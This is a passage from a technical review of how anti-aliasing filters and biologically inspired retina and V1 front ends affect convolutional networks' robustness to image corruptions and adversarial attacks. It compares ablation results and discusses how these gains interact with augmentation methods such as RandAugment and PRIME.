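| Without contrast normalization | 41.7% | 39.2% | 37.6% | 30.4% | 53.4% | 70.7% |
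| Without subcortical noise | 41.9% | 39.9% | 35.8% | 32.2% | 53.8% | 72.6% |
| Without the V1 stage | 42.7% | 41.2% | 37.4% | 32.6% | 54.2% | 71.6% |
| With the extra connection | 42.1% | 40.0% | 37.6% | 30.8% | 53.8% | 70.7% |

The best network on corrupted images has no V1 stage. Removing it raised accuracy by 0.8 points on corrupted images and 1.2 on clean ones. Rearranging four rows of the table shows how the two stages interact:

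| Accuracy on corrupted images | No V1 stage | V1 stage |
|---|---|---|
| No subcortical stage | 38.8% | 40.4% |
| Subcortical stage | 42.7% | 41.9% |

On corruptions, the V1 stage adds 1.6 points to an ordinary ResNet-50 but subtracts 0.8 from a network that already has the subcortical stage. The benefits of the two stages therefore seem to overlap, although Piper and colleagues describe the combination as synergistic. Removing the V1 stage also removes its noise, which may explain some of the 0.8-point recovery. The V1 stage helps more against adversarial attacks, raising accuracy from 51.8% to 53.8% on a set of weak attacks.

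Removing contrast normalization changed accuracy on corrupted images by only 0.2 points, well within the variation between runs. Without normalization, small bright areas on dark backgrounds produced enormous values and destabilised training, so Piper and colleagues also changed light adaptation to leave very dark pixels out of the mean. That second change could have hidden a small effect, but if normalization contributed much to robustness, the difference should have been larger.

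Contrast normalization did make the network more like V1. Removing it lowered the surround modulation score from 0.614 to 0.370, about the same as the VOneNet's. Removing the M pathway lowered the score to 0.393 and left accuracy on corrupted images essentially unchanged. These two parts account for most of the EVNet's improved match to V1, but neither measurably improves its robustness.

The P pathway, which carries all the colour and the finest detail, matters most for accuracy. Removing it lowered accuracy by about ten points on clean images and seven on corrupted ones. The network without it had the highest V1 property score of any variant, 0.845, and a shape bias of 77.8%, but its average accuracy on cartoons, drawings and other unfamiliar styles was 33.6%, compared with 38.1% for the full EVNet. A network can therefore gain a strong shape bias by discarding colour and texture, without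 recognising objects any better.

Light adaptation is the other deterministic part that clearly affects robustness to corruptions. Removing it lowered accuracy by 1.5 points overall and by 4.4 points on noise corruptions. Moving all the model's noise from the subcortical stage to the V1 stage left average accuracy on corruptions at 41.9% but raised clean accuracy by more than two points. It also lowered accuracy under weak attacks from 53.8% to 48.5%, so the location of the noise seems to matter more for attacks than for corruptions.

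The ablation supports the claim that a fixed subcortical front end with colour-opponent filters, light adaptation and noise improves ResNet-50's accuracy on corrupted images, mainly noisy ones, while lowering its accuracy on clean images by about four points. It doesn't support the broader claim that each biological stage adds robustness to corruptions. With only two runs per variant, differences of a few tenths of a point mean little, but the broader claim requires a gain from the V1 stage, and the experiment found a loss.

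### The earlier version on Tiny ImageNet

The first version of the design, which Piper and colleagues tested on Tiny ImageNet in 2024, gave better evidence for cumulative gains. It used a simpler RetinaBlock that took its filter sizes directly from published measurements, applied contrast normalization only in the M pathway, and had no noise. A network with this block alone was a "RetinaNet" (unrelated to the object detector of that name), and one that added a noise-free V1 block after it was an EVNet.

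Averaging their results over the 15 corruptions, with four training runs per network, gives:

| Fixed stages | ResNet-18, clean | ResNet-18, corrupted | VGG-16, clean | VGG-16, corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.0% | 22.0% | 45.1% | 16.8% |
| V1 | 57.4% | 24.3% | 43.1% | 17.3% |
| Retina and LGN | 57.6% | 24.7% | 43.7% | 19.1% |
| Both | 55.7% | 26.0% | 43.6% | 20.4% |

Piper and colleagues report relative gains of 18.1% for the EVNet with ResNet-18 and 20.7% with VGG-16, which are absolute gains of 3.9 and 3.6 points on very low baselines. The later ImageNet gain of 3.1 points is nearly as large, but it is only 8% in relative terms.

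On Tiny ImageNet, adding the V1 stage to the retinal one gained 1.3 points with each backbone, whereas on ImageNet it lost 0.8. The small EVNet also improved accuracy on snow from 23.7% to 30.1% and on fog from 20.7% to 25.3%, while the ImageNet version did worse than its baseline on weather as a group. Noise may explain both differences, since Baidya and colleagues found that V1 noise lowers accuracy on fog. But image size, training and filter parameters also changed between the two papers, and all the ImageNet variants include noise. Training an EVNet on ImageNet without noise in either block would help show whether noise is responsible.

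### Divisive normalization and push-pull inhibition

Contrast normalization is a form of divisive normalization, which divides a neuron's response by the pooled activity of other neurons. In the visual cortex, the pool can include neurons that respond to other features at the same position. In 2022, Cirincione and colleagues built a divisive normalization block with learned pools that cover nearby positions and other channels. *Explaining V1 Properties with a Biologically Constrained Deep Learning Architecture* (Pogoncheff, Granley and Beyeler, 2023) reports that this block improved robustness to corruptions and brought some response properties closer to those of V1.

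Pogoncheff and colleagues designed their own variant, tuned normalization, in which channels suppress each other in a fixed pattern:

$$x'_c = \frac{x_c}{1+\sum_k p_k x_k}.$$

The weights $p_k$ form a bell curve centred on the channel halfway round the list from channel $c$, and the width of the curve is learned during training. If $x_c$ is 4 and the weighted average of the opposing channels is 1, the output is 2. If that average rises to 3, the output falls to 1.

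They put this layer into the early part of a ResNet-50, trained the network on ImageNet at 64 by 64 pixels, and then retrained only its final classifier on Tiny ImageNet. Accuracy on corrupted images rose from 27.8% to 28.3%. The standard deviation over three runs was 0.4 points for the baseline and 0.6 for the modified network, so the gain could easily be due to chance. Accuracy on noise fell slightly, from 20.7% to 20.5%. Adding difference-of-Gaussians filters with trainable widths gave 27.7%, no better than the baseline.

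Their most V1-like networks were much less robust. One network combined tuned normalization, centre-surround filters, unshared local filters and cortical magnification, which gives the centre of the image more space, as V1 does. This raised the overall V1 score from 0.550 to 0.605 but lowered accuracy on corrupted images to 23.1%. Clean accuracy also fell from 74.2% to 69.4%, mainly because of cortical magnification. As in the EVNet ablation, matching V1 more closely did not improve accuracy on corrupted images.

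In push-pull inhibition, another feature of V1, a cell's preferred pattern of light and dark excites it, and the same pattern with light and dark reversed inhibits it. Strisciuglio and colleagues (2020) and Bennabhaktula and colleagues (2024) built this into convolutional networks by combining the outputs of filters with opposite polarity. Piper and colleagues cite both among the designs that made networks more robust.

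The SubcorticalBlock contains the simplest form of push-pull without needing separate filters for it. If two cells have identical filters of opposite sign, their rectified responses to a filtered value $r$ are $\max(r,0)$ and $\max(-r,0)$, and subtracting them gives

$$\max(r,0)-\max(-r,0) = r.$$

A response of 3 gives 3 − 0 = 3, and a response of −2 gives 0 − 2 = −2, so the block returns each value unchanged. Changing the strength of the inhibition would only change the slope for negative values, as a leaky ReLU does. For push-pull to do more than an ordinary activation function, the two filters must differ in shape as well as sign.

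### Sparse contrast and coupled photoreceptors

Some retina-inspired front ends leave out both the V1 stage and the noise. *Improved Robustness from Biologically Inspired Sparse Contrast Representations* (Stracke, Nimmermann and colleagues, 2025) describes one that converts an image to greyscale or opponent colours, or keeps its original colours, and then subtracts the average of five increasingly blurred copies. This leaves values near zero in smooth areas and larger ones at edges. An optional last step sets the smallest values to zero.

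They tested it mainly on segmentation, where a network labels every pixel. They trained on Cityscapes, a set of ordinary street scenes, and tested on ACDC, which has similar scenes in fog, rain, snow and darkness. The score is mean intersection over union, the overlap between predicted and true regions divided by their combined area. The last column gives the best of the three colour versions for each network:

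| Network | Ordinary images | Contrast images |
|---|---|---|
| DeepLabV3+ | 23.6 | 34.6 |
| UPerNet | 25.7 | 29.2 |
| SegFormer | 41.1 | 38.9 |
| Mask2Former | 42.1 | 46.8 |
| InternImage | 72.0 | 68.4 |

Three networks improve and two get worse, including the strongest by a wide margin. The method helps most in night scenes, which Stracke and colleagues emphasise, but much of that benefit comes from discarding colour. With a small DeepLabV3+ on the nighttime dataset Dark Zurich, greyscale alone raised the score from 9.6 to 17.1, and adding contrast extraction raised it to 19.1. The other networks did better at night with greyscale alone than with both greyscale and contrast extraction.

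Sparsity itself did not make the networks more robust, but it did little harm. Networks trained on full contrast images kept nearly all their accuracy when Stracke and colleagues set 60% to 70% of the values to zero, while doing the same to ordinary pixels steadily lowered accuracy. Sparse contrast images could therefore reduce the data that a camera has to transmit. On corrupted CIFAR-100 images, contrast extraction helped with most corruptions, but not with impulse noise, some blurs, elastic distortion, pixelation or JPEG compression.

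Yue, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Retina gap junctions support the robust perception by warping neural representational geometries*, model an earlier part of the retina. Neighbouring photoreceptors exchange current through electrical connections called gap junctions. In their filter, each pixel drives one simulated cell with voltage $V_i$:

$$c_m\frac{dV_i}{dt} = -g_L(V_i-E_L)+\sum_j g_{\text{gap}}(V_j-V_i)+I_i.$$

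Here $I_i$ is the current from the pixel, $c_m$ is the cell's capacitance, and $g_L$ is the conductance through which its voltage leaks back towards the resting level $E_L$. The sum pulls each cell's voltage towards those of its neighbours. The simulation runs for 300 milliseconds, and the classifier receives each cell's peak voltage.

This is essentially a blur. For a steady input along one row of cells, setting the derivative to zero gives a wave of frequency $\omega$ a gain of

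$$\frac{1}{1+\frac{g_{\text{gap}}}{g_L}(2-2\cos\omega)}$$

relative to uniform light. With the values Yue and colleagues used, a leak of 1.4 nanosiemens and a coupling of 5, the finest stripes keep 6.5% of their amplitude. With a coupling of 0.5, they keep 41%.

On greyscale CIFAR-10 images, a ResNet-50 with the filter had 47.5% accuracy under an iterative adversarial attack, while networks protected by JPEG compression or reduced bit depth fell to about 10%. Adding salt-and-pepper noise during training raised the filtered network's accuracy to 83.1%. However, the attack was computed without accounting for the filter. When Yue and colleagues rewrote the filter as a recurrent network and let the attack's gradients pass through it, the attack succeeded. They compare the original setup to biology, where the cortex sends no feedback to the retina, but an attacker who knows the filter doesn't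 need such a connection. They did not test common corruptions, so the filter's value for noisy or blurred photographs is unknown.

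## What produces the gains

Filters before downsampling and V1 front ends both improve accuracy on some corrupted images, but each changes several things at once, so researchers have to separate the effects to explain the gains. A blur filter reduces aliasing and widens the region of the image that each output depends on. The VOneBlock, a V1 front end, combines fixed filters with random noise.

### The argument for anti-aliasing

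The argument that anti-aliasing makes a network robust has four steps:

1. Strided layers alias.
2. Low-pass filtering before these layers reduces the aliasing.
3. With less aliasing, features stay more stable when the image shifts.
4. Features that are stable under shifts also resist corruptions.

Direct evidence that strided layers alias comes from Ribeiro and Schön, who found aliasing in about half of the frequency components at a ResNet-34's subsampling steps. The blur filters' frequency responses show that blurring reduces this aliasing, but only partly, because short filters have a gradual cutoff and later nonlinearities create new high frequencies.

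Reducing aliasing makes features more stable, but the effect of blur pooling on ImageNet is modest. Azulay and Weiss found that even with blur pooling, a one-pixel shift could change the label of up to 20% of atypical images, which they attributed to the nonlinearities. The alias-free ConvNeXt supports this explanation. Its consistency under cyclic shifts rose from 97% to 100% only when Michaeli and colleagues removed the aliasing in its activations. Polyphase sampling, from *Truly shift-invariant convolutional neural networks*, also gives perfect invariance to whole-pixel cyclic shifts, without any blur.

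A guarantee of stable features under shifts doesn't establish that those features resist corruptions, because a shift moves pixel values while a corruption changes them. Measurements also don't show that the two kinds of robustness reliably go together. Hossain and colleagues' network was more consistent under shifts than the blur-pooling network they compared it with, but it lost more accuracy under corruption. Widening the filter in Zhang's ResNet-50 from three weights to five raised consistency under shifts but also slightly raised the error on all three kinds of noise. Testing a polyphase network without blur on ImageNet-C would separate the effects of invariance and filtering, but Chaman and Dokmanić didn't run that test.

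### Regularisation, receptive fields and smoother activations

If shift stability doesn't explain the gain on corruptions, regularisation might. Zhang suggests that blurring acts as a regulariser and produces a "smoother feature extractor". In a VGG network, he measured the learned convolution filters' total variation, which is higher when neighbouring weights differ more. Adding fixed blur filters made the learned filters smoother throughout the network, and stronger blur made them smoother still.

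On small images, blurring seems to improve accuracy partly by substituting for training on shifted images. When Zhang trained a VGG-13 on CIFAR-10 without random shifts, the [1,4,6,4,1] blur filter raised accuracy from 91.6% to 93.2%. With random shifts, it lowered accuracy from 93.4% to 93.1%. Consistency rose in both cases. Substituting for shifted training images can't be the whole explanation, because blurring also improved accuracy on ImageNet, where training already includes random crops.

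General regularisation also doesn't explain why it matters so much where the filters are placed. Filtering three skip connections raised ResNet-50's accuracy, while filtering every convolution lowered it by more than two points. Too much regularisation can hurt accuracy, but aliasing theory predicted which layers would benefit from filtering.

Another possibility is the larger receptive field, the region of the image that can affect a given output. *Impact of Aliasing on Generalization in Deep Convolutional Networks* includes a control for this. Vasconcelos and colleagues moved the subsampling forward into the blur, so that the learned convolution after it ran on the coarser map. A kernel of the same size then covers about twice the width of the original map. These are the accuracies with a three-weight filter, compared with 76.49% for the unfiltered network:

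| Filtered part of ResNet-50 | Filter after the layer | Enlarged receptive field |
|---|---|---|
| Strided convolutions in the main path | 76.88% | 76.64% |
| Max pooling | 76.56% | 74.88% |
| First convolution | 76.10% | 75.27% |

The enlarged version did worse in all three places, which suggests that the wider view didn't produce the gain. The control is imperfect, though, because the enlarged version's learned layer works on a map that has already lost detail, which could hide a benefit from the wider view.

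The control also doesn't cover the strided skip connections, where filtering helps most. A 1 by 1 kernel covers a single position on either grid, so moving the subsampling forward would give the same network as an ordinary blur before the convolution. But the blur itself widens the skip connection's receptive field from one position to nine. A better control would use a filter such as [1,0,1]/2, which is as wide as [1,2,1]/4 but passes the highest frequency at full strength with its sign reversed. For now, the best evidence against the receptive-field explanation is that widening the skip filters from three weights to seven lowered accuracy from 77.15% to 76.83%.

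Zhang's blur comes after the ReLU, so it also smooths the activation function's output. To test whether smoother activations are enough, Vasconcelos and colleagues added no filters and replaced the ReLU with Swish, $x/(1+e^{-x})$, which bends gradually near zero. This network had an mCE of 71.6, compared with 71.2 for an unfiltered ReLU network trained in the same code for the same 180 epochs. Both are at least five points below the published ResNet-50's 76.7, so that gap is not due to Swish. Swish lowered clean error slightly, from 22.6% to 22.4%, but did not improve mCE, so smoother activations are unlikely to explain the filters' gain on corruptions.

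### Removing one frequency band at a time

The filters might also help simply by teaching the network to ignore high frequencies, where much of the noise is. Such a network should perform better than an ordinary one when high frequencies are missing from an image, and worse when low frequencies are missing.

Vasconcelos and colleagues tested this by dividing the spectrum of the test images into 16 bands and deleting one at a time, without retraining. The anti-aliased network was more accurate than the ordinary one whichever band was missing, and using 8 or 32 bands gave similar results. By contrast, a network trained with RandAugment, which applies random distortions to the training images, beat the ordinary network only when the lowest frequencies were missing.

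The lead in all 16 bands is weaker evidence than it seems, because the anti-aliased network was already more accurate on intact images (77.76% compared with 77.36%), and a network that is 0.4 points better on everything would also lead in every band. It would be more informative to compare how much accuracy each network lost relative to its own accuracy on intact images. The result is still evidence against a simple trade in which the filters improve the use of low frequencies at the expense of high ones, or the reverse.

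### Which corruptions a low-pass filter should help

Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, explain the uneven effects of robustness methods by the frequencies that each corruption alters. They subtract the original image $X$ from its corrupted copy $C(X)$ and calculate the share of the difference's energy that lies at high frequencies:

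$$\frac{\lVert H(C(X)-X)\rVert^2}{\lVert C(X)-X\rVert^2},$$

where $H$ is a high-pass filter. Gaussian noise spreads its energy evenly over all frequencies. Natural images have most of their energy at low frequencies, so noise counts as a high-frequency corruption by comparison. Blur removes fine detail, so it too mainly alters high frequencies. Fog and reduced contrast mainly alter low ones.

Yin and colleagues measured which frequencies a network is sensitive to by adding one wave of fixed strength at a time to the test images and recording the error. An ordinary network was sensitive to all but the lowest frequencies. Training on images with Gaussian noise made it much less sensitive to high frequencies but more sensitive to the lowest. A network that relies on low frequencies should therefore do better on noise and blur and worse on fog and contrast changes.

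To test this, they trained a ResNet-50 with a low-pass filter in front of it. The filter kept a central square of 45 by 45 frequencies out of 224 by 224, which is a cut-off of about 0.1 cycles per pixel. The table compares this filter with blur pooling and two V1 front ends. Each result is the change in accuracy, in percentage points, from that experiment's own baseline. The first two columns of results are for ResNet-50 on ImageNet, and the last two are for ResNet-18 on Tiny ImageNet, from Barbulescu and colleagues and Baidya and colleagues.

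| Test images | Low-pass filter on the image | Blur pooling, [1,4,6,4,1] | V1 filters without noise | Low-frequency V1 filters with noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | −5.4 | +0.9 | −1.1 | −19.9 |
| Gaussian noise | +4.1 | +4.4 | +3.4 | +11.4 |
| Shot noise | +6.0 | +4.7 | +4.6 | +9.6 |
| Defocus blur | +7.8 | +1.1 | +0.5 | +18.9 |
| Frosted glass blur | +18.1 | +2.0 | +0.1 | +12.5 |
| Fog | −16.8 | +2.8 | +1.2 | −8.9 |
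| Contrast | −9.8 | +3.1 | −0.4 | −5.8 |
| Brightness | −7.6 | +0.5 | +1.7 | −6.2 |

The low-pass filter on the image and the low-frequency version of the VOneBlock both match the frequency account's predictions in every row. Blur pooling doesn't, because it helps with fog and contrast as well as noise, and a network that had merely learned to ignore fine detail should get worse on fog and contrast. The V1 filters without noise fit the account only slightly better than blur pooling does, with a small loss on contrast and a small gain on fog.

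Blur pooling therefore differs from blurring the input image. The network's first convolution still receives all the fine detail, and before any blur is applied it can turn some of that detail into slower variation, such as a map of where a fine texture occurs. That would explain why clean accuracy rises instead of falling. The design of Vasconcelos and colleagues, which also filters inside the network, shows no penalty on fog either.

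The noise results also suggest that removing high-frequency noise isn't enough to make a network robust to noise. Gaussian noise is spread evenly across frequencies, so the image filter, which keeps only 4% of them, removes about 96% of the noise energy. But accuracy on Gaussian noise rises only from 44.9% to 49.0%, whereas training on noisy images raises it to 69.6%. A network trained only on smooth images probably depends heavily on the remaining frequencies, where even a little noise can cause errors.

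Yin and colleagues document limits to the frequency account. They created "fog noise", random noise with the same average spectrum as the fog corruption, and trained a CIFAR-10 network on it. The network became less sensitive to low-frequency waves, as intended, but its accuracy on the heaviest fog fell from 74.3% to 46.3%. They suggest that a network can easily learn to ignore high frequencies but not low ones, because low frequencies carry most of the content of natural images. The account also fits JPEG compression poorly, since the low-pass filter improved accuracy on it by 4.0 points on CIFAR-10 but lowered it by 9.4 points on ImageNet.

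*Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models* (Krishnamachari, Ng and Foo, 2023) found that the frequencies a network depends on vary with the dataset, training method and architecture. The same filter may therefore help one network but not another.

### From resemblance to V1 to robustness

The argument for V1 front ends is that people and other primates recognise objects in conditions in which networks make mistakes. If V1's representation of images contributes to this, networks with a similar representation should be more robust. *Increasing neural network robustness improves match to macaque V1 eigenspectrum* lists the main evidence. Networks that matched macaque V1 more closely were harder to fool with adversarial images, and training a network to imitate recordings from mouse or monkey V1 made it more robust.

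These results don't establish that resembling V1 makes a network more robust. According to that paper's title, making a network more robust also makes it more like V1. Some third property could also cause both.

Li, Ortega Caro and colleagues (2023), in *Robust deep learning object recognition models rely on low frequency information*, propose that the third property is a preference for low frequencies. They studied a ResNet-18 trained to imitate mouse V1 and a VGG-19 trained to predict monkey V1 responses, both of which improved most on the noise corruptions. To measure each network's preference, they combined the low frequencies of one image with the high frequencies of another and varied the cutoff between them to find the crossover frequency at which the network was equally likely to choose either image's class. A lower crossover means a stronger reliance on low frequencies. As a fraction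 of the Nyquist frequency, it fell from 0.53 to 0.37 with the mouse data and from 0.43 to 0.38 with the monkey data.

Li and colleagues also built a control with no biological component, a ResNet-18 that applies a fixed Gaussian blur to its input. It was more robust than ordinary networks to both corruptions and adversarial attacks on CIFAR-10. When they varied the width of the blur and plotted corruption accuracy against crossover frequency, most of the other robust networks they tested fell close to the resulting curve. The exceptions were networks trained specifically for corruptions. Imitating V1 may therefore help largely because it discourages the network from using fine detail, which a blur does more simply.

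### Does the match to V1 matter?

Barbulescu and colleagues tested the biological explanation most directly by comparing two noise-free filter banks. The bank drawn from measured V1 distributions was about two points more accurate on corrupted images than the bank drawn from uniform distributions.

To find the source of the difference, they estimated the influence of each group of similar filters by multiplying its number of channels by its average response and by the average weight that the next layer gave it. The backbones gave similar weights to similar filters in both banks (a correlation of 0.75), but the groups' total influence was uncorrelated (0.18). The two backbones had learned to use the filters in much the same way, so the difference came from which filters were available and how strongly they responded.

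The matched bank passes fine detail more weakly than the uniform bank, because its average response falls as the preferred frequency rises and the uniform bank's does not. This supports the objection that the matched bank is just a better low-pass filter. Barbulescu and colleagues reject that objection because both banks have similar numbers of high-frequency filters and the matched bank is slightly more accurate on clean images, but counting filters ignores how strongly they respond.

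The results on individual corruptions suggest more strongly that the filters' shapes matter beyond their overall frequency bias. The matched bank beats the uniform one by 1.3 points on fog, 0.8 on contrast and 3.1 on brightness, all corruptions on which a low-pass filter should do worse.

The filters may not need to match V1 to improve robustness. Baidya and colleagues' middle-frequency block matches V1's distribution of frequencies less closely than the standard block does, but it was 5.5 points more accurate on corrupted images. In the EVNet ablation, the parts that most improved the match to V1 had no measurable effect on accuracy under corruption.

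### Injected noise

Baidya and colleagues also compared the V1 block with a method that uses no neuroscience. They trained an ordinary ResNet-18 with Gaussian noise (standard deviation 0.6) added to half of its training images. The table gives changes relative to a ResNet-18 trained without noise. The figures for the V1 blocks are equally weighted averages of their results on the four corruption groups.

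| Network on Tiny ImageNet | Corrupted images | Clean images |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 with Gaussian noise training | +11% | −6% |
| Standard VOneBlock | +9% | −11% |
| VOneBlock without noise | +5% | −5% |
| VOneBlock, middle frequencies only | +35% | −16% |

Noise training gives about the same benefit as the standard block and reduces clean accuracy by roughly half as much. It has an advantage in this test because Gaussian noise is one of the 15 corruptions and two others resemble it.

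Gaussian noise training and the VOneBlock both lower accuracy on fog and contrast. When Yin and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 with Gaussian noise added to its images, its accuracy fell from 57.2% to 47.4% on fog and from 44.5% to 35.8% on contrast. Adding the VOneBlock's noise to its filters also lowered accuracy on both corruptions, so the standard block's losses there look more like a side effect of noise than a property of V1's filters.

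To test robustness to adversarial attacks, Su and Kempe replaced the whole VOneBlock with a scattering transform, a fixed cascade of wavelet filters not based on neural recordings, and added Gaussian noise of constant strength. On CIFAR-10, under attacks that changed pixels by up to eight brightness levels, a version with 56.3% clean accuracy kept 20.7% accuracy, compared with 9.5% for a VOneBlock model with 58.7% clean accuracy. Without noise, both designs fell below 1% accuracy under attack.

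The effect of the noise depends on the filters before it, at least for attacks. Constant Gaussian noise worked well after the wavelets, but after the V1 filters it left accuracy under attack at almost zero. The V1 block became modestly robust only when the noise grew with the response, as it does in real neurons.

Injected noise best explains the standard VOneBlock's gains on common corruptions. Removing the noise eliminates about two thirds of the block's advantage on noisy images, and ordinary noise training produces a similar overall result. Filtering is the second-best explanation. The choice of frequencies determines how the block handles blur, and restricting it to middle frequencies improves robustness more than any other single change to the block. Similarity to biology is the weakest explanation. Filters sampled from the measured biological distributions outperformed uniformly sampled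 ones, but a filter bank that departs from those distributions performed better still.

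## Whether the gains last with augmentation, larger backbones and more data

Nearly all the gains above come from networks of modest size, trained on ImageNet or smaller datasets with light augmentation (random changes to the training images). Larger networks, more data or stronger augmentation might shrink the modified networks' advantage or remove it entirely. They might also make ordinary networks so stable that any remaining advantage no longer matters. Each outcome needs separate evidence, because the two kinds of network could perform equally well and still both fail under shifts and corruptions.

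### Training on shifted images

The simplest way to teach a network to tolerate shifts is to shift its training images. Zhang trained a VGG-13 on CIFAR-10 with and without random shifts, then tested it on randomly shifted images:

| Filter | Consistency, no shifts in training | Consistency, shifts in training | Accuracy, no shifts in training | Accuracy, shifts in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
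| None | 88.1% | 96.6% | 87.4% | 93.8% |
| [1,2,1] | 93.9% | 98.0% | 91.4% | 93.6% |
| [1,4,6,4,1] | 96.3% | 98.4% | 92.6% | 93.2% |
| Seven weights | 98.1% | 98.8% | 93.0% | 93.2% |

With [1,4,6,4,1], the widest filter that Zhang recommends for general use, the lead in consistency over the ordinary network falls from 8.2 points to 1.8 when training includes shifted images. Much of that drop is unavoidable, because the ordinary network then has little room left to improve. The filter reduces the share of image pairs that receive different labels from 11.9% to 3.7% without shifted training images and from 3.4% to 1.6% with them, so it still removes about half of the instability that remains after augmentation.

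The accuracy gain from anti-aliasing disappears when the training data includes shifted images. On shifted test images, the filter raises accuracy by 5.2 points when the network is trained without shifts, but lowers it by 0.6 points when it is trained with them. With shifts in training, the filtered network predicts the same class for different shifts of an image more often than the unfiltered one.

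The effect on accuracy depends on the network. Zhang also tested a DenseNet, which already averages neighbouring values when it downsamples. When the network was trained on shifted images, replacing the averaging with a [1,4,6,4,1] filter raised consistency from 97.7% to 98.8% and accuracy from 94.4% to 94.5%.

These test images resemble the training images, which favours augmentation. When Chaman and Dokmanić turned the images upside down, the network trained on shifted images lost more consistency than the one that blurs before downsampling.

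### RandAugment with filters

*Impact of Aliasing on Generalization in Deep Convolutional Networks* combines anti-aliasing filters in ResNet-50 with RandAugment's random distortions. It leaves out the distortions that overlap with ImageNet-C, such as changes in contrast and brightness.

| ResNet-50 | Epochs | mCE | Clean error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filters | 90 | 70.0 | 22.5% |
| No filters | 180 | 71.2 | 22.6% |
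| RandAugment | 180 | 67.4 | 22.8% |
| RandAugment and filters | 180 | 65.5 | 21.6% |
| RandAugment and Swish | 180 | 66.9 | 21.9% |
| RandAugment, Swish and filters | 180 | 64.9 | 21.2% |

The filters lower mCE by 1.9 points with RandAugment and by 2.0 when the network also uses the smoother Swish activation, so there is no sign here that augmentation makes them redundant. Without augmentation, a filtered network trained for 90 epochs has an mCE 1.2 points lower than an unfiltered one trained for 180.

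The same is true of clean accuracy. After 180 epochs, the filters add 0.4 points without RandAugment and 1.1 points with it (from 77.32% to 78.45%). A supplementary table gives 78.85% for the network with both, but that figure doesn't match its clean error of 21.6% and is probably a misprint.

As before, much of the gain on corrupted images reflects higher overall accuracy. The 1.9-point drop in mCE corresponds to a drop of roughly 1.5 percentage points in raw error, and clean error fell by 1.2 points.

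The individual corruption errors suggest why the two methods combine well:

| Corruption error | No augmentation | RandAugment | RandAugment and filters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise, average of three | 71.3 | 59.3 | 59.3 |
| Frosted glass blur | 87 | 90 | 84 |
| Zoom blur | 76 | 80 | 76 |
| Pixelation | 81 | 86 | 82 |
| Fog | 51 | 44 | 41 |
| JPEG compression | 67 | 64 | 61 |

RandAugment improves results on noise by twelve points, and adding the filters brings no further gain there. But RandAugment worsens results on frosted glass, zoom blur and pixelation, and the filters recover most or all of that loss. These three corruptions account for half of the filters' total improvement. This fits the frequency-band test by Vasconcelos and colleagues, since blur and pixelation mainly destroy fine detail. In that test, RandAugment helped only when the lowest frequencies were missing, and adding the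 filters removed that weakness.

Training methods alone can lower corruption error more than filters do. RandAugment lowers mCE by 3.8 points, twice as much as the filters. ANT, which trains a classifier against a second network that generates harmful noise, reaches an mCE of 63.0 without filters, though with a higher clean error of 23.9%. Vasconcelos and colleagues didn't try filters with ANT. Since ANT's advantage comes mostly from noise, where filters added nothing to RandAugment, the result of combining filters with RandAugment may not carry over to ANT.

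None of these networks has solved the problem. An mCE of 64.9 corresponds to a wrong answer on about half of all corrupted images.

### PRIME with the V1 front ends

PRIME is a stronger augmentation method that draws its distortions from very broad random distributions. Piper and colleagues used it to train ResNet-50, the VOneNet and the EVNet, with three runs of each:

| Network | Corrupted, no PRIME | Corrupted, PRIME | Clean, no PRIME | Clean, PRIME |
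|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 39.1% | 52.6% | 75.4% | 76.0% |
| VOneNet | 40.4% | 53.4% | 72.9% | 74.0% |
| EVNet | 41.9% | 53.2% | 70.4% | 72.0% |

PRIME adds 13.5 points to the ordinary ResNet-50's accuracy on corrupted images and slightly raises its clean accuracy. With PRIME, the VOneNet's lead over the ResNet-50 on corrupted images falls from 1.3 points to 0.8, and the EVNet's falls from 2.8 to 0.6. (Another table in the same paper gives 38.8% for ResNet-50 without PRIME, which would make the leads without PRIME 0.3 points larger.) The remaining leads are larger than the spread between runs, so they are probably real. But the EVNet no longer beats the VOneNet, so the EVNet's retina and LGN stages add no measurable benefit on corruptions when PRIME is used.

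The loss of clean accuracy shrinks much less, from 2.5 points to 2.0 for the VOneNet and from 5.0 to 4.0 for the EVNet. One way to weigh the two is to ask what share of a user's images would have to be corrupted, in the manner of ImageNet-C, for the front end to give more correct answers overall. If a front end gains $g$ points on corrupted images and loses $l$ on clean ones, that share is $l/(l+g)$:

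| Front end | Break-even share, no PRIME | Break-even share, PRIME |
|---|---|---|
| VOneNet | 66% | 71% |
| EVNet | 64% | 87% |

With PRIME, an EVNet is worth using for accuracy only if nearly nine images in ten are corrupted.

Piper and colleagues describe the benefits of PRIME and the front ends as additive, and at one point as synergistic. For the VOneNet, the benefits are nearly additive. Adding the separate gains of PRIME and the front end predicts 53.9% accuracy on corrupted images, and the network reached 53.4%. For the EVNet, the same calculation predicts 55.4%, but the network reached 53.2%, so most of its front end's gain overlaps with PRIME's.

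Combining the EVNet with PRIME looks better under adversarial attack. Over the full set of attacks, PRIME raised ResNet-50's average accuracy from 8.3% to 14.3% and the EVNet's from 28.3% to 30.7%, so the EVNet's lead fell only from 20.0 points to 16.4. The 16.4-point lead accounts for almost nine tenths of the 6.2-point improvement that the paper's abstract reports for the EVNet over PRIME alone. On cartoons, drawings and other unfamiliar styles, by contrast, the EVNet's lead fell from 4.8 points to 1.4.

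Adversarial training can also make ResNet-50 resist attacks without a front end. The adversarially trained model averaged 31.3% accuracy under attack, slightly more than the EVNet with PRIME, but its clean accuracy was only 62.4%, compared with 72.0% for the EVNet. For attacks of this strength, defending with the front end reduces clean accuracy less.

### Deeper networks and other backbones

Zhang's results for four ResNets show how the effect of blur pooling changes with depth. These are the figures for the [1,4,6,4,1] filter on ImageNet:

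| Network | Accuracy gain in points | Consistency, ordinary | Consistency, blurred | Reduction in disagreements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 1.6 | 85.1% | 88.3% | 21% |
| ResNet-34 | 0.9 | 87.6% | 89.5% | 16% |
| ResNet-50 | 0.9 | 89.2% | 91.3% | 20% |
| ResNet-101 | 0.6 | 89.8% | 91.7% | 19% |

The accuracy gain shrinks with depth, but the filter removes about a fifth of the disagreements in nearly every network. Depth and the filter seem to help separately, and a ResNet-34 with the filter is slightly more consistent than an ordinary ResNet-50. The exact figures depend on the baseline. With Zou and colleagues' better-matched ResNet-101, the reduction would be closer to an eighth.

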